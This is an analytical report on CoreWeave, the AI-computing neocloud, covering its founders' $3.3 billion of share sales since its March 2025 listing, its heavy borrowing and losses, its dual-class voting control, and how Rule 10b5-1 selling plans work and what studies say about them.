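# CoreWeave: its founders' share sales, its debt and investors' doubts

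## CoreWeave, its founders and the reports of October 2026

CoreWeave is a US company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence and borrows heavily to buy the chips. *CoreWeave's Founders Have Sold $3.3 Billion of Stock Since Its IPO* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that three of its co-founders had sold that amount since it listed in March 2025, based on a total from regulatory filings that came out on October 16, 2026. By then the shares had fallen more than 60% from their June 2025 peak. A projection from about the same time put the company's total debt at 6.3 times annual earnings by the end of 2026.

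In June 2026, Bloomberg Tax's *CoreWeave Founders Have Sold $2.3 Billion in Stock Since IPO* (2026) had already reported that the company's executives had together sold more than $2.3 billion in stock. The same three people accounted for most of the sales. The stock was then still trading at more than double its listing price.

### From Ethereum to Nvidia chips

Investors call CoreWeave a neocloud, meaning a company whose main business is renting out AI chips in data centers. Its customers are mostly firms that train or run AI models and need thousands of chips working together. A neocloud buys the chips, finds a building with enough electricity and hires people to keep the machines running, so that customers don't have to, and charges them for the use. The big general cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) also rent out AI chips, alongside storage, databases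 and most other computing services a business might want.

Three commodity traders founded CoreWeave in 2017, and its first business was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum (Sternlicht, 2025, *Two months after CoreWeave's IPO fizzled, the AI company has surged 250%*). At the time, Ethereum's network paid miners to perform enormous numbers of calculations, which they did on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that can carry out many small calculations at once. Training an AI model involves much the same kind of work. In 2019 the company turned to renting out computing power, and Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, later supplied it with chips and invested in it.

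Data center companies usually state their size in electrical power. CoreWeave had more than 1.7 gigawatts in use at the end of September 2026, double the amount at the start of the year, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). It had contracts for over 4.6 gigawatts in total.

People disagree about why companies as large as Microsoft rent from the much smaller CoreWeave. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Sternlicht in June 2025 that CoreWeave's one attraction was that it could build quickly while Microsoft and Google were short of Nvidia chips. He expected that need to disappear before their three- to five-year contracts ended. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in December 2025 that the company had designed its data centers and software from scratch for AI work, and was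 also inventing a way to finance them (Goldman, 2025, *CoreWeave CEO*). Demand has held up since then, but with contracts of that length, it is too early in the autumn of 2026 to say whether Luria was wrong.

Intrator is chairman as well as chief executive. Brian Venturo is chief strategy officer and Brannin McBee is chief development officer. None of the three came from the technology industry, as Fortune (2025) noted in June 2025. The same article gave Bloomberg's estimates that Venturo was worth $6.4 billion and McBee $4.7 billion. Much of that wealth came from the rise in CoreWeave's share price.

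### The listing of March 2025

CoreWeave first sold shares to the public on March 28, 2025, in an initial public offering (IPO) on the Nasdaq exchange. Investors were doubtful, so the company cut both the price and the number of shares on offer. It sold about 37.5 million shares at $40 each, raising $1.5 billion. Nvidia supported the sale with an order of about $250 million, a sixth of the total, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *CoreWeave三位联合创始人自IPO以来合计套现33亿美元，公司发言人称其仍合计持股约20%* (2026). Because Nvidia supplies CoreWeave's chips, its order makes the $1.5 billion a weaker sign of outside demand. The stock closed one cent above $40 on its first day of trading.

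Intrator later called the listing "incredibly successful" given its timing, days before President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. The shares recovered quickly and by June 6, 2025 were up about 250%, which valued the company at roughly $70 billion. Many analysts who covered CoreWeave could not explain the rise. Nick Del Deo of the research firm MoffettNathanson told Sternlicht that nothing in the company's fundamentals supported a change of that size.

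Part of the explanation may be that few shares were available to buy. Insiders could not sell during the lockup, a set period after the listing, while demand from individual investors was strong. Some of the buying may also have come from short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If the price rises instead, they can be forced to buy quickly. The founders could sell once the lockup ended in August 2025.

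### One dollar through the business

Suppose CoreWeave borrows a dollar to buy Nvidia chips and the servers that hold them. It must repay the dollar with interest on agreed dates, however well or badly the business does. The chips need space and power in a data center, which CoreWeave often leases, and engineers have to connect and test them before a customer will pay. Interest accrues throughout those months. Once the chips are working, the customer pays to use them. CoreWeave uses that money to cover its running costs, then the interest, then installments of the principal (the sum it borrowed), and whatever is left belongs to shareholders.

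That last claim is called equity. On a balance sheet, it is what a company owns minus everything it owes. CoreWeave (2026) listed $77.1 billion of assets and $72.0 billion of liabilities at the end of June 2026, which leaves $5.0 billion of equity. If the assets were worth 7% less than the accounts assume, the book equity would be gone. The shares' market value is much higher, at about $34 billion based on the October 16 closing price of $61.39 and the average share count of the second quarter. That price rests on profits that buyers expect in later years.

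CoreWeave also borrows by issuing bonds, which are loans that investors can sell to one another. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price. If a bond pays $9 a year and repays $100 at the end, a buyer who pays $90 earns 10% a year from the interest alone and gains another $10 at repayment. So yields rise when bond prices fall. Higher yields also matter to the company, because a company whose existing bonds yield 10% will find it hard to sell new ones that yield much less.

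According to the accounts for the second quarter of 2026, running costs such as power, rent and salaries took about 41 cents of each dollar of revenue. The other 59 cents were what the company calls adjusted EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation, amortization and some other items, such as pay in stock. Interest took 25 of those cents, leaving 34.

The business looks profitable on those numbers, but they leave out the cost of the chips. Chips wear out and become outdated, so accountants spread their purchase price over the years the company expects to use them. This yearly charge is called depreciation. Together with amortization, the equivalent for assets such as software, it came to 54 cents per dollar of revenue, more than the 34 cents remaining. Stock-based pay for employees took another 6 cents and tax took 2, while other income added 5. The result was a loss of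 24 cents per dollar of revenue.

CoreWeave paid for its chips when it bought them, so depreciating them later uses no cash. Lenders therefore tend to look first at EBITDA, which excludes depreciation. It is a fair measure of what a company has available for interest in a given year. Over a longer period, it makes a business that must replace its main asset every few years look financially stronger than it is.

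In that quarter CoreWeave's operations brought in $679 million in cash after interest, while the company spent $6.4 billion on property and equipment. It also repaid $3.9 billion of debt, more than its revenue for the period. It covered the shortfall with new borrowing, which totaled $13.5 billion. Fast-growing companies like this typically show a similar pattern, because they pay for chips before the chips earn anything, but it leaves CoreWeave dependent on lenders' willingness to keep lending.

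Selling new shares is the other way to raise money. The company never has to repay that money, but each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company, which is called dilution. CoreWeave's average share count rose from 487 million in the second quarter of 2025 to 551 million a year later. An investor who owned 1% at the start and neither bought nor sold shares would have ended with about 0.88%. Some of the new shares went to Nvidia, which invested $2 billion in January 2026 at $87.20 a share.

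### Revenue and losses

The table compares the first three quarters of 2025 and 2026, in millions of dollars. The first-quarter figures are CoreWeave's half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. EconoTimes reported the revenue for the third quarter of 2026, and the loss for that quarter also appears in dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026).

| Period | Revenue 2025 | Revenue 2026 | Net loss 2025 | Net loss 2026 |
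|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 982 | 2,078 | 315 | 740 |
| April to June | 1,212 | 2,575 | 290 | 626 |
| July to September | 1,365 | 3,661 | 110 | 709 |
| Nine months | 3,559 | 8,314 | 715 | 2,075 |

CoreWeave's last forecast for 2025 revenue was $5.05 billion to $5.15 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Its forecast for 2026, which it raised in November, is $13 billion to $13.3 billion.

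Revenue for the nine months grew 2.3 times and the net loss 2.9 times. Whether the business is becoming less profitable as it grows depends on the measure. After the second-quarter results, Axios' *Understanding the surge in CoreWeave's stock* noted that the loss per dollar of sales had doubled, from 11 cents to 22. That is true of the company's adjusted figures, but under standard accounting rules the loss was 24 cents in both years. Over nine months, the loss under standard rules rose from 20 cents to 25, a smaller increase than the adjusted figures suggest.

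In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million, so its chips earned more than it cost to run them and write them down. The company still lost money because its net interest was $846 million, about four times that profit. It expects interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the fourth quarter. To break even, it needs operating profit to grow faster than its interest bill, which also rises each time the company expands.

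### Why investors read the two reports together

When a founder sells shares, the money goes to the founder, not the company. Other shareholders are not diluted, because no new shares are issued. In a narrow sense, then, the $3.3 billion does not affect whether CoreWeave can pay its debts.

Investors connected the founders' share sales with CoreWeave's fundraising because insiders were reducing their stake while the company asked others to fund it. The founders sold $2.4 billion of stock between January and mid-October 2026. In the first half of that year, CoreWeave sold almost $3.0 billion of new shares to private investors and took on $16.7 billion of new debt. Some of those who funded it have done poorly. At the October 16 close, the shares Nvidia bought in January were worth about 30% less than it paid.

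A company spokesperson described the sales as "pre-scheduled, fully disclosed, and entirely standard," and said that the founders still own about 20% of the company between them. People with most of their wealth in one stock have good reason to sell some of it, whatever they think of its prospects. But the founders know more than any lender about how quickly the data centers are going up and how firm the customers' plans are. That knowledge matters more at a heavily indebted company, because lenders are paid first and shareholders would bear the loss from even a modest disappointment. If investors take the founders' sales as a bad sign and ask for higher yields, CoreWeave will also pay more to borrow the money it needs to finish building.

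## What the three founders sold and what they still hold

Venturo, McBee and Intrator received $3.3 billion before tax, roughly a third each, for the shares they sold between August 2025 and mid-October 2026. *跑得比谁都快！CoreWeave三位创始人自IPO以来已套现33亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, broke the total down by founder and gave each founder's sales as a percentage of the shares he held on the day of the listing, excluding options. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars. McBee's figure for 2025 and both of Venturo's yearly figures are estimates, found by subtracting the published numbers from the totals.

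| Founder | 2025 | 2026 to mid-October | Total | Portion of listing-day shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venturo | about 300 | about 900 | over 1,200 | over 35% |
| McBee | about 480 | 577 | 1,060 | 40.4% |
| Intrator | under 70 | over 907 | under 1,000 | 16.5% |
| All three | about 900 | 2,400 | 3,300 | |

Intrator sold almost as much stock as McBee in dollar terms, but he started with far more, so that was about a sixth of his shares, while McBee has sold two-fifths of his. By October, McBee held nearly 40% of his wealth in cash and similar assets, according to Bloomberg's billionaires index, as cited by 东方财富网.

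The three founders also sold $488 million of stock in 2023 and 2024, before CoreWeave went public, according to its prospectus. They sold it through tender offers, in which a buyer offers existing shareholders a set price. The $3.3 billion does not include these sales, so the founders' gross proceeds since 2023 are about $3.8 billion.

### The pace since August 2025

The lockup ended in mid-August 2025, about two months after the share price peaked, so none of the founders could sell on the market at the top. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Insiders Sold $1 Billion Post-IPO as AI Rich Cash Out* (2025) reported that McBee sold $426 million of stock in the third quarter of 2025, so nearly all of his sales that year came in the six or seven weeks after the lockup ended. Jack Cogen, a director who is not one of the three founders, sold $477 million.

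Cogen's sales make some of the later totals hard to compare. In late January 2026, TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) put insiders' sales at about $1.6 billion, based on Form 144 filings, which are notices of intent to sell. That total includes people other than the three founders. The $2.3 billion that Bloomberg Tax reported in June may also include others, although Oninvest's *CoreWeave founders sold $2.3 billion worth of stock with their IPO* attributed the full amount to the three founders.

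The founders' own yearly totals are a safer guide. They sold about $0.9 billion in the four and a half months of 2025 that followed the lockup, or $200 million a month. In the first nine and a half months of 2026 they sold $2.4 billion, or about $250 million a month. Ehsan was right that the selling had sped up, but the monthly rate rose by about a quarter. The 2026 total is almost three times the 2025 total largely because the founders could sell for less than half of 2025. The number of shares sold may have risen faster than the dollar amounts, since the price was lower for parts of 2026.

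The selling shifted from Venturo toward Intrator. Venturo sold $734 million in the second quarter of 2026, the second most of any insider at a US company. Oninvest put his sales for the year at about $833 million by early June, so he has sold little since. Intrator sold less than $70 million in 2025, but then ranked among the five largest insider sellers in the country for two quarters in a row. The founders' total sales rose from $2.3 billion in June to $3.3 billion in October, and Intrator and McBee probably accounted for most of the increase.

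### How a founder's shares reach the market

CoreWeave has two classes of stock in circulation: Class A shares, which trade on the Nasdaq and carry one vote each, and Class B shares, which do not trade and carry ten votes each. CoreWeave's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which it sends shareholders before the annual meeting, shows that on April 15, 2026, the three founders, with their families, trusts and companies, owned all of the roughly 100 million Class B shares.

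To sell a Class B share, a founder first converts it into one Class A share. The conversion is free and doesn't change the share's value, but it permanently removes nine of the share's ten votes. Two weeks after the date of the ownership table, CoreWeave had 98.0 million Class B shares outstanding (CoreWeave, 2026), so the founders had converted about 2.0 million by then. At $109 a share, the price the trading firm Jane Street paid for new CoreWeave stock on April 15, those were worth about $218 million. A conversion doesn't always lead to a sale, but the date of this share count falls in the quarter when Venturo sold most heavily.

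Some of the founders' stock starts out as options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. In mid-April the three had options on about 7.5 million shares that they could exercise within 60 days. A September 2024 agreement lets them exchange Class A shares from their older awards for Class B shares. Class B shares carry ten votes each, so the founders can exercise an option and keep that voting power as long as they don't sell.

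The founders hold much of their stock through companies and trusts. Intrator controls Omnadora Capital, a company that held 24.6 million Class B shares in April, more than the 21.9 million he held directly. Venturo and McBee each use several grantor retained annuity trusts, which can pass the growth in an asset's value to heirs with little gift tax. Counting only sales from the founders' personal accounts would miss much of the selling.

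US rules require insiders to report a sale on Form 4 within two business days. A Form 4 that McBee filed with the US securities regulator, the SEC (2026), covers sales on July 6, 2026. That day, McBee, his spouse and two family entities each converted Class B shares into Class A shares and sold all of the Class A shares they received.

| Seller | Shares converted and sold | Proceeds before tax |
|---|---|---|
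| McBee | 144,000 | $12.40 million |
| His spouse | 25,000 | $2.15 million |
| A trust for his spouse and child | 25,000 | $2.15 million |
| A family company he manages | 3,000 | $0.26 million |
| Total | 197,000 | $16.97 million |

The broker sold the shares in many small trades, at prices from $82.62 to $87.51. The form groups the trades into five price bands and gives the average price for each. In the largest band, McBee's own account sold 92,037 shares at an average of $86.4038, for $7.95 million. Sales by all four sellers across all the bands add up to the $16.97 million, or about $86.13 a share.

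McBee directly owned 323,263 Class A shares both before the conversion and after the sale. His Class B holdings fell, leaving 6.33 million in his own name. The 197,000 shares sold had carried 1.97 million votes when the family held them as Class B stock, but carried only 197,000 votes once the buyers owned them.

The form is also only the first of two parts, so the family's total for the day was probably higher. McBee made the sales under a Rule 10b5-1 plan, a schedule set in advance, which he had adopted on March 5. For sales in February he used a plan from September 2025, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Brannin McBee* (2026). Between April 15 and the end of July 6, the four sellers' Class B holdings fell by 1.5 million shares, or 11%.

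Intrator's sales look even more regular. On July 28 he sold 200,000 shares from his own account and 107,692 through Omnadora, at roughly $65 to $69 each, according to Filings Track's *CoreWeave, Inc. CEO and President Michael N Intrator sold a total of* (2026). At those prices, the sales would have brought in $20 million to $21 million. The summary listed Omnadora's remaining holding as zero, but that can only refer to Class A shares, because Omnadora had held 24.6 million Class B shares three months earlier. Intrator's own Class A holding fell from 5.27 million in mid-April to 2.28 million after the July 28 sale. Fifteen sales of 200,000 shares, one for each Tuesday in the period, would account for that drop almost exactly.

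### The average price

The filings list every sale price, but the founders' average can be estimated more quickly. 金融界 reported that at the closing price of $69.69 on October 15, 2026, the shares the founders had sold were worth nearly a third less than they had received for them. Their average price was therefore just under $100 if the difference was 30%, or about $104.50 if it was exactly a third. At an average of about $102, they would have sold some 32 million shares.

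A separate count of Intrator's sales gives a similar result. Dunya News' *CoreWeave CEO Intrator sells nearly $1 billion in shares since IPO* (2026), drawing on Reuters' reading of the filings, reported that he and entities linked to him had sold more than 10 million shares for nearly $1 billion, an average of a little under $100 per share.

The founders did much better than they would have in mid-October, but on average they received only a little over half of the June 2025 peak price of about $184, which was 359% above the listing price. Some sales did no better than a sale in October would have. Intrator's on July 28 brought slightly less per share than the October 15 close.

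### How much of the company they still own

In June, Bloomberg put the founders' remaining stake at about 18%, according to Oninvest. In October, a CoreWeave spokesperson said they held about 20%. The founders sold about $1 billion of stock over those four months, so their stake can hardly have grown. The two percentages must reflect different dates or different ways of counting.

The October figure fits the ownership table from April, when the founders and their families held 106.0 million of the 543.0 million shares outstanding, or 19.5%. Including the options and stock awards they could turn into shares within 60 days, the figure is 20.6%. The spokesperson also said that the founders were three of the company's six largest shareholders. In the April table, the six largest are Magnetar (an investment firm), Intrator, Nvidia, Venturo, Jane Street and McBee. CoreWeave may well have taken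 both claims from that table, which was six months old by October.

Bloomberg's 18% makes sense as a June estimate based on issued shares alone. Venturo had sold heavily since April, and the founders needed to sell only about 8 million shares, net of any new ones they received, to go from 19.5% to 18%. The $1 billion of sales since June came to 10 million to 14 million shares, depending on the price, or about 2% of the company. On the same basis, that would leave the founders with about 16% in October, or slightly more counting their options. This is a rough estimate, and new stock awards could have added a little, but 20% looks too high for the shares they owned then.

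Official filings also calculate ownership percentages from different share counts. PortfolioSavvy (2026) reproduced a filing that listed Venturo as holding 28.0 million shares, or 6.2%, at the end of March. That percentage implies a total of about 450 million shares, which is close to the number of Class A shares but well below the total for both classes. His holding is about 5.2% of both classes combined.

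At the October 15 close, a 16% stake was worth about $6.1 billion and a 20% stake about $7.7 billion. Even on the lower figure, the founders held nearly twice as much in CoreWeave stock as they had taken out, before tax, since the listing. 东方财富网 reported that their combined paper wealth fell by $15 billion from the peak in June 2025 to mid-October 2026.

### Voting control

The sales have had much less effect on who controls the company. In April, Intrator had 38.70% of the votes, Venturo 20.30% and McBee 14.59%, according to the *Proxy Statement*. Each percentage assumes that only that founder exercises his options, so the three can't be added exactly. Counting only issued shares, the three together had about 70% of the votes with 19.5% of the stock. Intrator needed only one of the other two to vote with him for a majority.

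Each Class B share carries ten votes, so a group that owns only Class B stock keeps its majority until it holds less than one-eleventh of all shares. CoreWeave had about 551 million shares in mid-October, which puts the threshold at about 50 million. The founders had 98 million Class B shares at the end of April. They could sell almost half of those and still outvote everyone else, provided they voted together. Other shareholders would find it very hard to replace the board over the sales or the company's borrowing.

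Magnetar, which has both invested in CoreWeave and lent to it, has reportedly sold about $5.5 billion of the company's stock, two-thirds more than the three founders combined. In April its funds still had 77.7 million shares, counting 12.1 million they could buy under warrants, which are similar to options. That was more than Intrator had, but the shares were all Class A and gave Magnetar only 5.34% of the votes. Magnetar manages other people's money and has to return it eventually, which is an ordinary reason to sell after a large gain. Any account of the pressure on CoreWeave's share price still needs to include Magnetar's sales as well as the founders'.

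### The company's reply and Intrator's pause

CoreWeave's spokesperson defended the sales as personal financial planning that any responsible founder with so much in one stock would do. The claim that the sales were scheduled in advance and disclosed is fairly well supported. About $40 million of Intrator's sales, or about 4% of his total, took place outside any selling plan, according to Dunya News, but he made those to pay tax on stock awards as they vested. The Form 4 filings disclose the sales in detail, though adding up the different accounts takes some work.

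It is harder to judge whether the sales were also "entirely standard." TheEnergyMag considered none of the selling unusual on its own, because insiders at newly listed companies commonly sell once a lockup ends. The amounts are unusual, however, since few companies have two founders among the country's largest insider sellers in the same year.

On November 11, 2026, the day after CoreWeave published its third-quarter results, Intrator paused his share-selling plan. 정 (2026) reports in *코어위브 CEO, 주식 매각 중단⋯투자자 우려 진화* that he had sold 8.26 million shares under the plan since adopting it in November 2025. Intrator said the pause would last until the share price changed significantly, and that he might still sell shares to pay tax. Seyfferth (2026), in *CoreWeave-Chef Intrator stoppt seinen Aktienverkaufsplan*, took this to mean that he would wait until the price rises. The stock was up almost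 25% late that morning, probably in large part because the results had beaten expectations. 정 interpreted the pause as an attempt to calm investors, and mentioned no similar step by Venturo or McBee. If Seyfferth's reading is right, Intrator would resume selling after a lasting recovery in the stock.

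## Pre-arranged selling plans and what insider sales reveal

CoreWeave relies on Rule 10b5-1 to defend the sales. This US securities rule lets insiders arrange share sales in advance. A plan under the rule can protect a seller in court, but investors can learn little from it about why the seller wanted to sell, partly because outsiders never see some of the seller's most important choices.

### How a plan works

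US law forbids executives to trade their company's shares while they have material nonpublic information, meaning important facts the public doesn't know. At CoreWeave, that might be a delayed data center or an unannounced contract. Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Gaming the System* that executives learn such things regularly, so even those who sell only to diversify their investments risk breaking the law.

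Rule 10b5-1 allows executives to sell shares while they have inside information if the sale follows a plan they wrote when they had none. The plan sets the number of shares, the prices and the dates, or a formula that determines them, such as 10,000 shares every Tuesday if the price is above $80. The executive can also leave those decisions to someone else and give up any influence over them. After a waiting period, a broker carries out the orders without asking again. Even if the executive has learned bad news by then, the news did not prompt the sale.

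If a regulator or shareholder sues over the sale, the executive can use the plan as an affirmative defense, but must prove that it met the rule's conditions. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, these include having no inside information when adopting the plan and entering into it in good faith. An executive who signs a plan while hiding bad news cannot use this defense, even if the broker then trades automatically.

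### The 2022 amendments

The original rule required no wait between adopting a plan and selling under it, and the most common voluntary wait was 30 days, according to Hunton's *SEC Unanimously Approves New 10b5-1 Plan Conditions and Expands Required Disclosures*. In December 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) voted unanimously to tighten the rule. Officers and directors must now wait 90 days, or until two business days after the company files its accounts for the quarter in which they adopted the plan, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days.

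The start of sales under a plan is tied to the company's accounts because an executive who adopts a plan in March already has a good idea of how the first quarter is going. By the time the sales start, other investors have normally seen that quarter's results too.

When officers and directors adopt a plan, they must also certify that they have no inside information and are not using the plan to evade the law, according to *SEC Adopts Amendments Regarding Rule 10b5-1 Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (Guarcini, Hamlin and colleagues, 2022). The duty of good faith now continues for as long as the plan runs.

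The amendments also restrict overlapping plans. NASPP, an association for people who manage company stock plans, noted that without a limit, an insider could set up several plans with different schedules and cancel any that new information made unattractive. Insiders can now line up a second plan only if its sales begin after the first has finished, and they can adopt only one single-trade plan in any 12 months. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted that an insider who breaks these limits loses the legal defense. Shares sold to pay the tax on stock awards are exempt from the limits because the vesting date determines when those sales happen.

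If an insider changes the amount, price or timing of the sales, the SEC treats this as ending the old plan and adopting a new one, with a new waiting period, according to the law firm BakerHostetler. Companies must also disclose each quarter which officers and directors adopted or ended plans, including the dates and the maximum number of shares, but they can leave out the price terms.

### What the insider still decides

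An insider can choose when to adopt a plan, for example after the stock has risen sharply, and can set price limits that outsiders can't see. If the insider sells heavily under the plan one month and not at all the next, other shareholders can't tell whether the plan's dates or its price limits caused the difference.

Cancelling a plan is the most useful of these freedoms. Insider trading law applies to purchases and sales, and someone who cancels a sale has done neither. An executive who learns good news can therefore cancel the plan and keep the shares, while one who learns bad news can let the plan run. The good-faith duty limits this to some extent, because a badly timed cancellation could make a court doubt that the insider ever meant to follow the plan. That would weaken the defense for earlier sales.

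Intrator's pause in November 2026 shows that he had some control over his sales. But he paused the day after the company reported results, when insiders usually have the least information that other investors lack. If the pause counts as a change to the plan's timing, he needs a new plan to resume. Even if he had adopted one the day he paused, he could not have sold shares under it before February 9, 2027.

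The 90-day waiting period works best for information that will soon appear in quarterly accounts. Knowledge at Wharton raised the case of executives at vaccine makers, who might see three months ahead in a product's development. CoreWeave's founders may see further. Data centers take many months to build and customers negotiate contracts that last for years, so a founder could learn in spring of a problem that shareholders hear about only in autumn, and would still know more than they do after waiting 90 days.

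### What studies have found

Insider sales are generally a poor guide to a stock's future. Josef Lakonishok and Inmoo Lee (2001), in *Are Insider Trades Informative?*, studied companies on the three main US stock exchanges from 1975 to 1995. Insiders' purchases helped predict higher returns, mainly at smaller companies, but their sales had no predictive power. This makes sense because insiders sell for many reasons, such as to pay a tax bill, buy a house or settle a divorce, whereas an executive who buys more of a stock they already own a lot of probably expects it to rise.

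That study covers a period before Rule 10b5-1 existed. Alan Jagolinzer's *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (2009) examined sales under the plans and found that insiders tended to sell after their companies had done well and before the companies did badly. They also timed their sales better than colleagues who sold without plans, the opposite of what one would expect if the plans removed inside information from the decision. Many of the plans began shortly before bad news. Jagolinzer found weaker evidence that insiders ended plans early when good news was coming.

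Larcker and colleagues later examined a much larger sample of 20,595 plans and 55,287 sales worth $105.3 billion, made by 10,123 executives between January 2016 and May 2020, according to Vega Economics (2021). CoreWeave's three founders alone have sold shares worth about 3% of that amount in 14 months.

The study identified three warning signs of abuse: a short wait before the first sale, a plan with only one trade, and a plan that starts selling before the company announces results for the quarter in which the insider adopted it. The last appeared in 38% of plans. Executives whose plans had these features tended to avoid losses, but the researchers could not establish that any particular executive had used inside information (Cooley PubCo, 2021).

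The study's three tests are less informative about CoreWeave than they would have been in 2020. The amended rule bans short waits for officers and mostly rules out selling before the quarter's results, so any plan that complies with the law will pass two of the tests. The founders' known plans also pass the third, because none consists of a single trade, but nearly every executive's plan should pass by now. The adoption dates and the pattern of sales are more useful evidence.

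### The plans at CoreWeave

The table lists the plans with known adoption dates. The dates for McBee's second plan and both of director Jack Cogen's plans come from the quarterly report CoreWeave filed in May 2026. The others come from insiders' filings, as reproduced or described by PortfolioSavvy's *Brian M. Venturo* (2026), PortfolioSavvy (2025) and The Motley Fool's *CoreWeave's CEO Sold Stock as Revenue Doubled. Here's What to Know*.

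| Insider | Plan adopted | 90 days later | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venturo | May 21, 2025 | August 19, 2025 | Still selling in March 2026 |
| McBee | September 2, 2025 | December 1, 2025 | Sold on December 2, 2025 |
| Cogen | September 4, 2025 | December 3, 2025 | Ended the plan on March 3, 2026 |
| Intrator | November 20, 2025 | February 18, 2026 | Paused on November 11, 2026 |
| Cogen | March 3, 2026 | June 1, 2026 | Up to 6 million shares, from June 8 |
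| McBee | March 5, 2026 | June 3, 2026 | Up to 6 million shares, June 8 to August 26 |

The list omits more than $900 million of stock that McBee and Cogen sold between them in the third quarter of 2025, in sales that Bloomberg also described as pre-arranged. If they used Rule 10b5-1 plans, the 90-day wait means they adopted the plans by July 2, 2025.

Venturo adopted his plan less than eight weeks after the listing. The lockup ended at the close of trading on August 14, 2025, according to CoreWeave (2025), and his plan's 90-day waiting period ended five days later. He seems to have planned to sell almost as soon as he could. That is consistent with wanting cash after years of owning shares he could hardly sell, and it is hard to see how he could have predicted, from what he knew in May 2025, where the stock would be a year later.

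#### Venturo's Wednesdays

Some of Venturo's sales look automatic. On April 29, 2026, a company he manages and a family trust sold 61,539 and 15,385 shares, a total of 76,924 (Public Technologies, *CoreWeave CSO Brian Venturo disposes of USD 7,206,118 common shares*, 2026). Parameter (2026) reported a sale of exactly the same number on June 10. He also sold on February 18 and March 4. All four dates were Wednesdays, an even number of weeks apart. The price ranged from about $76 in the March sale to almost $115 in April, so he was not waiting for a high price.

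But this routine accounts for at most about a seventh of what he sold in the second quarter. Selling 76,924 shares every Wednesday would have brought in about $100 million of his $734 million total.

CoreWeave's list of plans adopted between January and March 2026 does not include one for Venturo, and a plan adopted on April 1 could not have allowed sales until June 30. So if the rest of his sales took place under plans, as the company has said of the founders' sales in general, he must have arranged them in 2025. He had most likely placed large orders to sell once the stock passed a certain price. It traded near $76 in early March and was well above $100 by late April. In that case, he would have chosen the price months earlier rather than reacted to bad news that spring. His price limits are not public, though, so this explanation for the largest group of sales by any of the founders is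 a guess.

#### McBee's plan of March 2026

McBee's second plan covered nine groups of shares, belonging to McBee, his spouse, and trusts and family companies. It allowed the sale of up to 6 million shares in total, or about 1.1% of the company. At the price Venturo had received the day before McBee adopted the plan, they were worth about $460 million. The broker could sell them only above certain prices, which CoreWeave did not disclose.

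On August 10, 2026, the day before CoreWeave announced its second-quarter results, family entities sold 53,000 shares under this plan for about $4.8 million. The Motley Fool's *Should You Worry That Another CoreWeave Insider Sold?* (2026) reported that the shares came from exercised options. The entities more likely converted Class B shares, since insiders' filings list those among "derivative" securities and the plan, as CoreWeave described it, includes no options.

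McBee adopted the plan 158 days before the sale, before the second quarter began, so he could not have based it on that quarter's results. The sale looks bad because it came the day before the company reported those results, when he would have known roughly what it was about to announce. But it was small next to the 6 million shares the plan allowed.

The share price is another reason to doubt that McBee adopted the plan because of bad news. It rose by about 25% between early March and June 9, the day after the plan's start date, when it closed at $95.74. If he expected a fall, it had not come three months later. The stock dropped below $70 in late July, during the selling period, but an insider would have needed unusual foresight to predict that in March.

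McBee seems to have wanted to sell soon. Under his September 2025 plan, he sold on the 91st day, about as early as the law allowed. His March plan allowed sales to start five days after the minimum wait. Starting early is legal and doesn't by itself suggest inside information, but it suggests he didn't want to diversify slowly.

#### Cogen's replacement plan

Cogen used the rule's flexibility most actively. On March 3, 2026, he ended a plan to sell up to 2 million shares and adopted one to sell up to 6 million. The new plan had price limits and could not start until June. CoreWeave's report doesn't give the number of shares left unsold under the old plan.

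If there were many, the switch was well timed. He stopped selling when the stock was near $76 and could start again when it was above $95. But he missed the chance to sell above $100 in April, which someone with detailed knowledge of the coming months might have tried to keep. The amendments let insiders replace a plan whose prices have become unattractive, but impose a new waiting period before they can sell under the replacement.

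### Diversification or doubt about the company

CoreWeave gave its fullest explanation in a June 2026 statement, quoted in 杨's *CoreWeave三位联创IPO以来套现逾23亿美元，机构股东抛售55亿美元*. The company said the founders strongly believed in its long-term growth and, like founders of many fast-growing listed technology companies, used the plans to get cash and diversify.

This is a reasonable explanation. A founder's salary, reputation and fortune all depend on the same company, and if a heavily indebted company fails, its shares can become worthless. Even after selling two-fifths of his shares, McBee had less than half of his wealth in cash and similar assets.

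Nejat Seyhun, a University of Michigan professor who studies insider trading, said that sales of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars attract attention, but they are so large because the founders owned so much to begin with. The company's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, had sold only $11.7 million of stock by June, but that was 21% of his holding, close to the nearly one-quarter that the founders had sold between them.

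Paul Meeks of the investment firm Freedom Capital Markets said that the founders' sales clearly looked bad, and that he had told CoreWeave's executives so in person several times. But he thought people were exaggerating the sales' effect, and his target price for the stock was $151, nearly 50% above its price at the time. He objected mainly because the sales hurt investors' confidence, and didn't argue that the founders knew of hidden trouble.

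A stronger criticism than Meeks's is that diversification explains a founder's first few hundred million dollars of sales better than the next few hundred million. By then the founder's family is financially secure whatever happens to the company. Continuing to sell at the same rate suggests that the founder doesn't see CoreWeave stock as a much better investment than the alternatives. That opinion would be ordinary for most shareholders, but it is harder to reconcile with Intrator's statement to analysts on August 11, 2026, reported by Ehsan, that "our conviction in our strategy has never been stronger."

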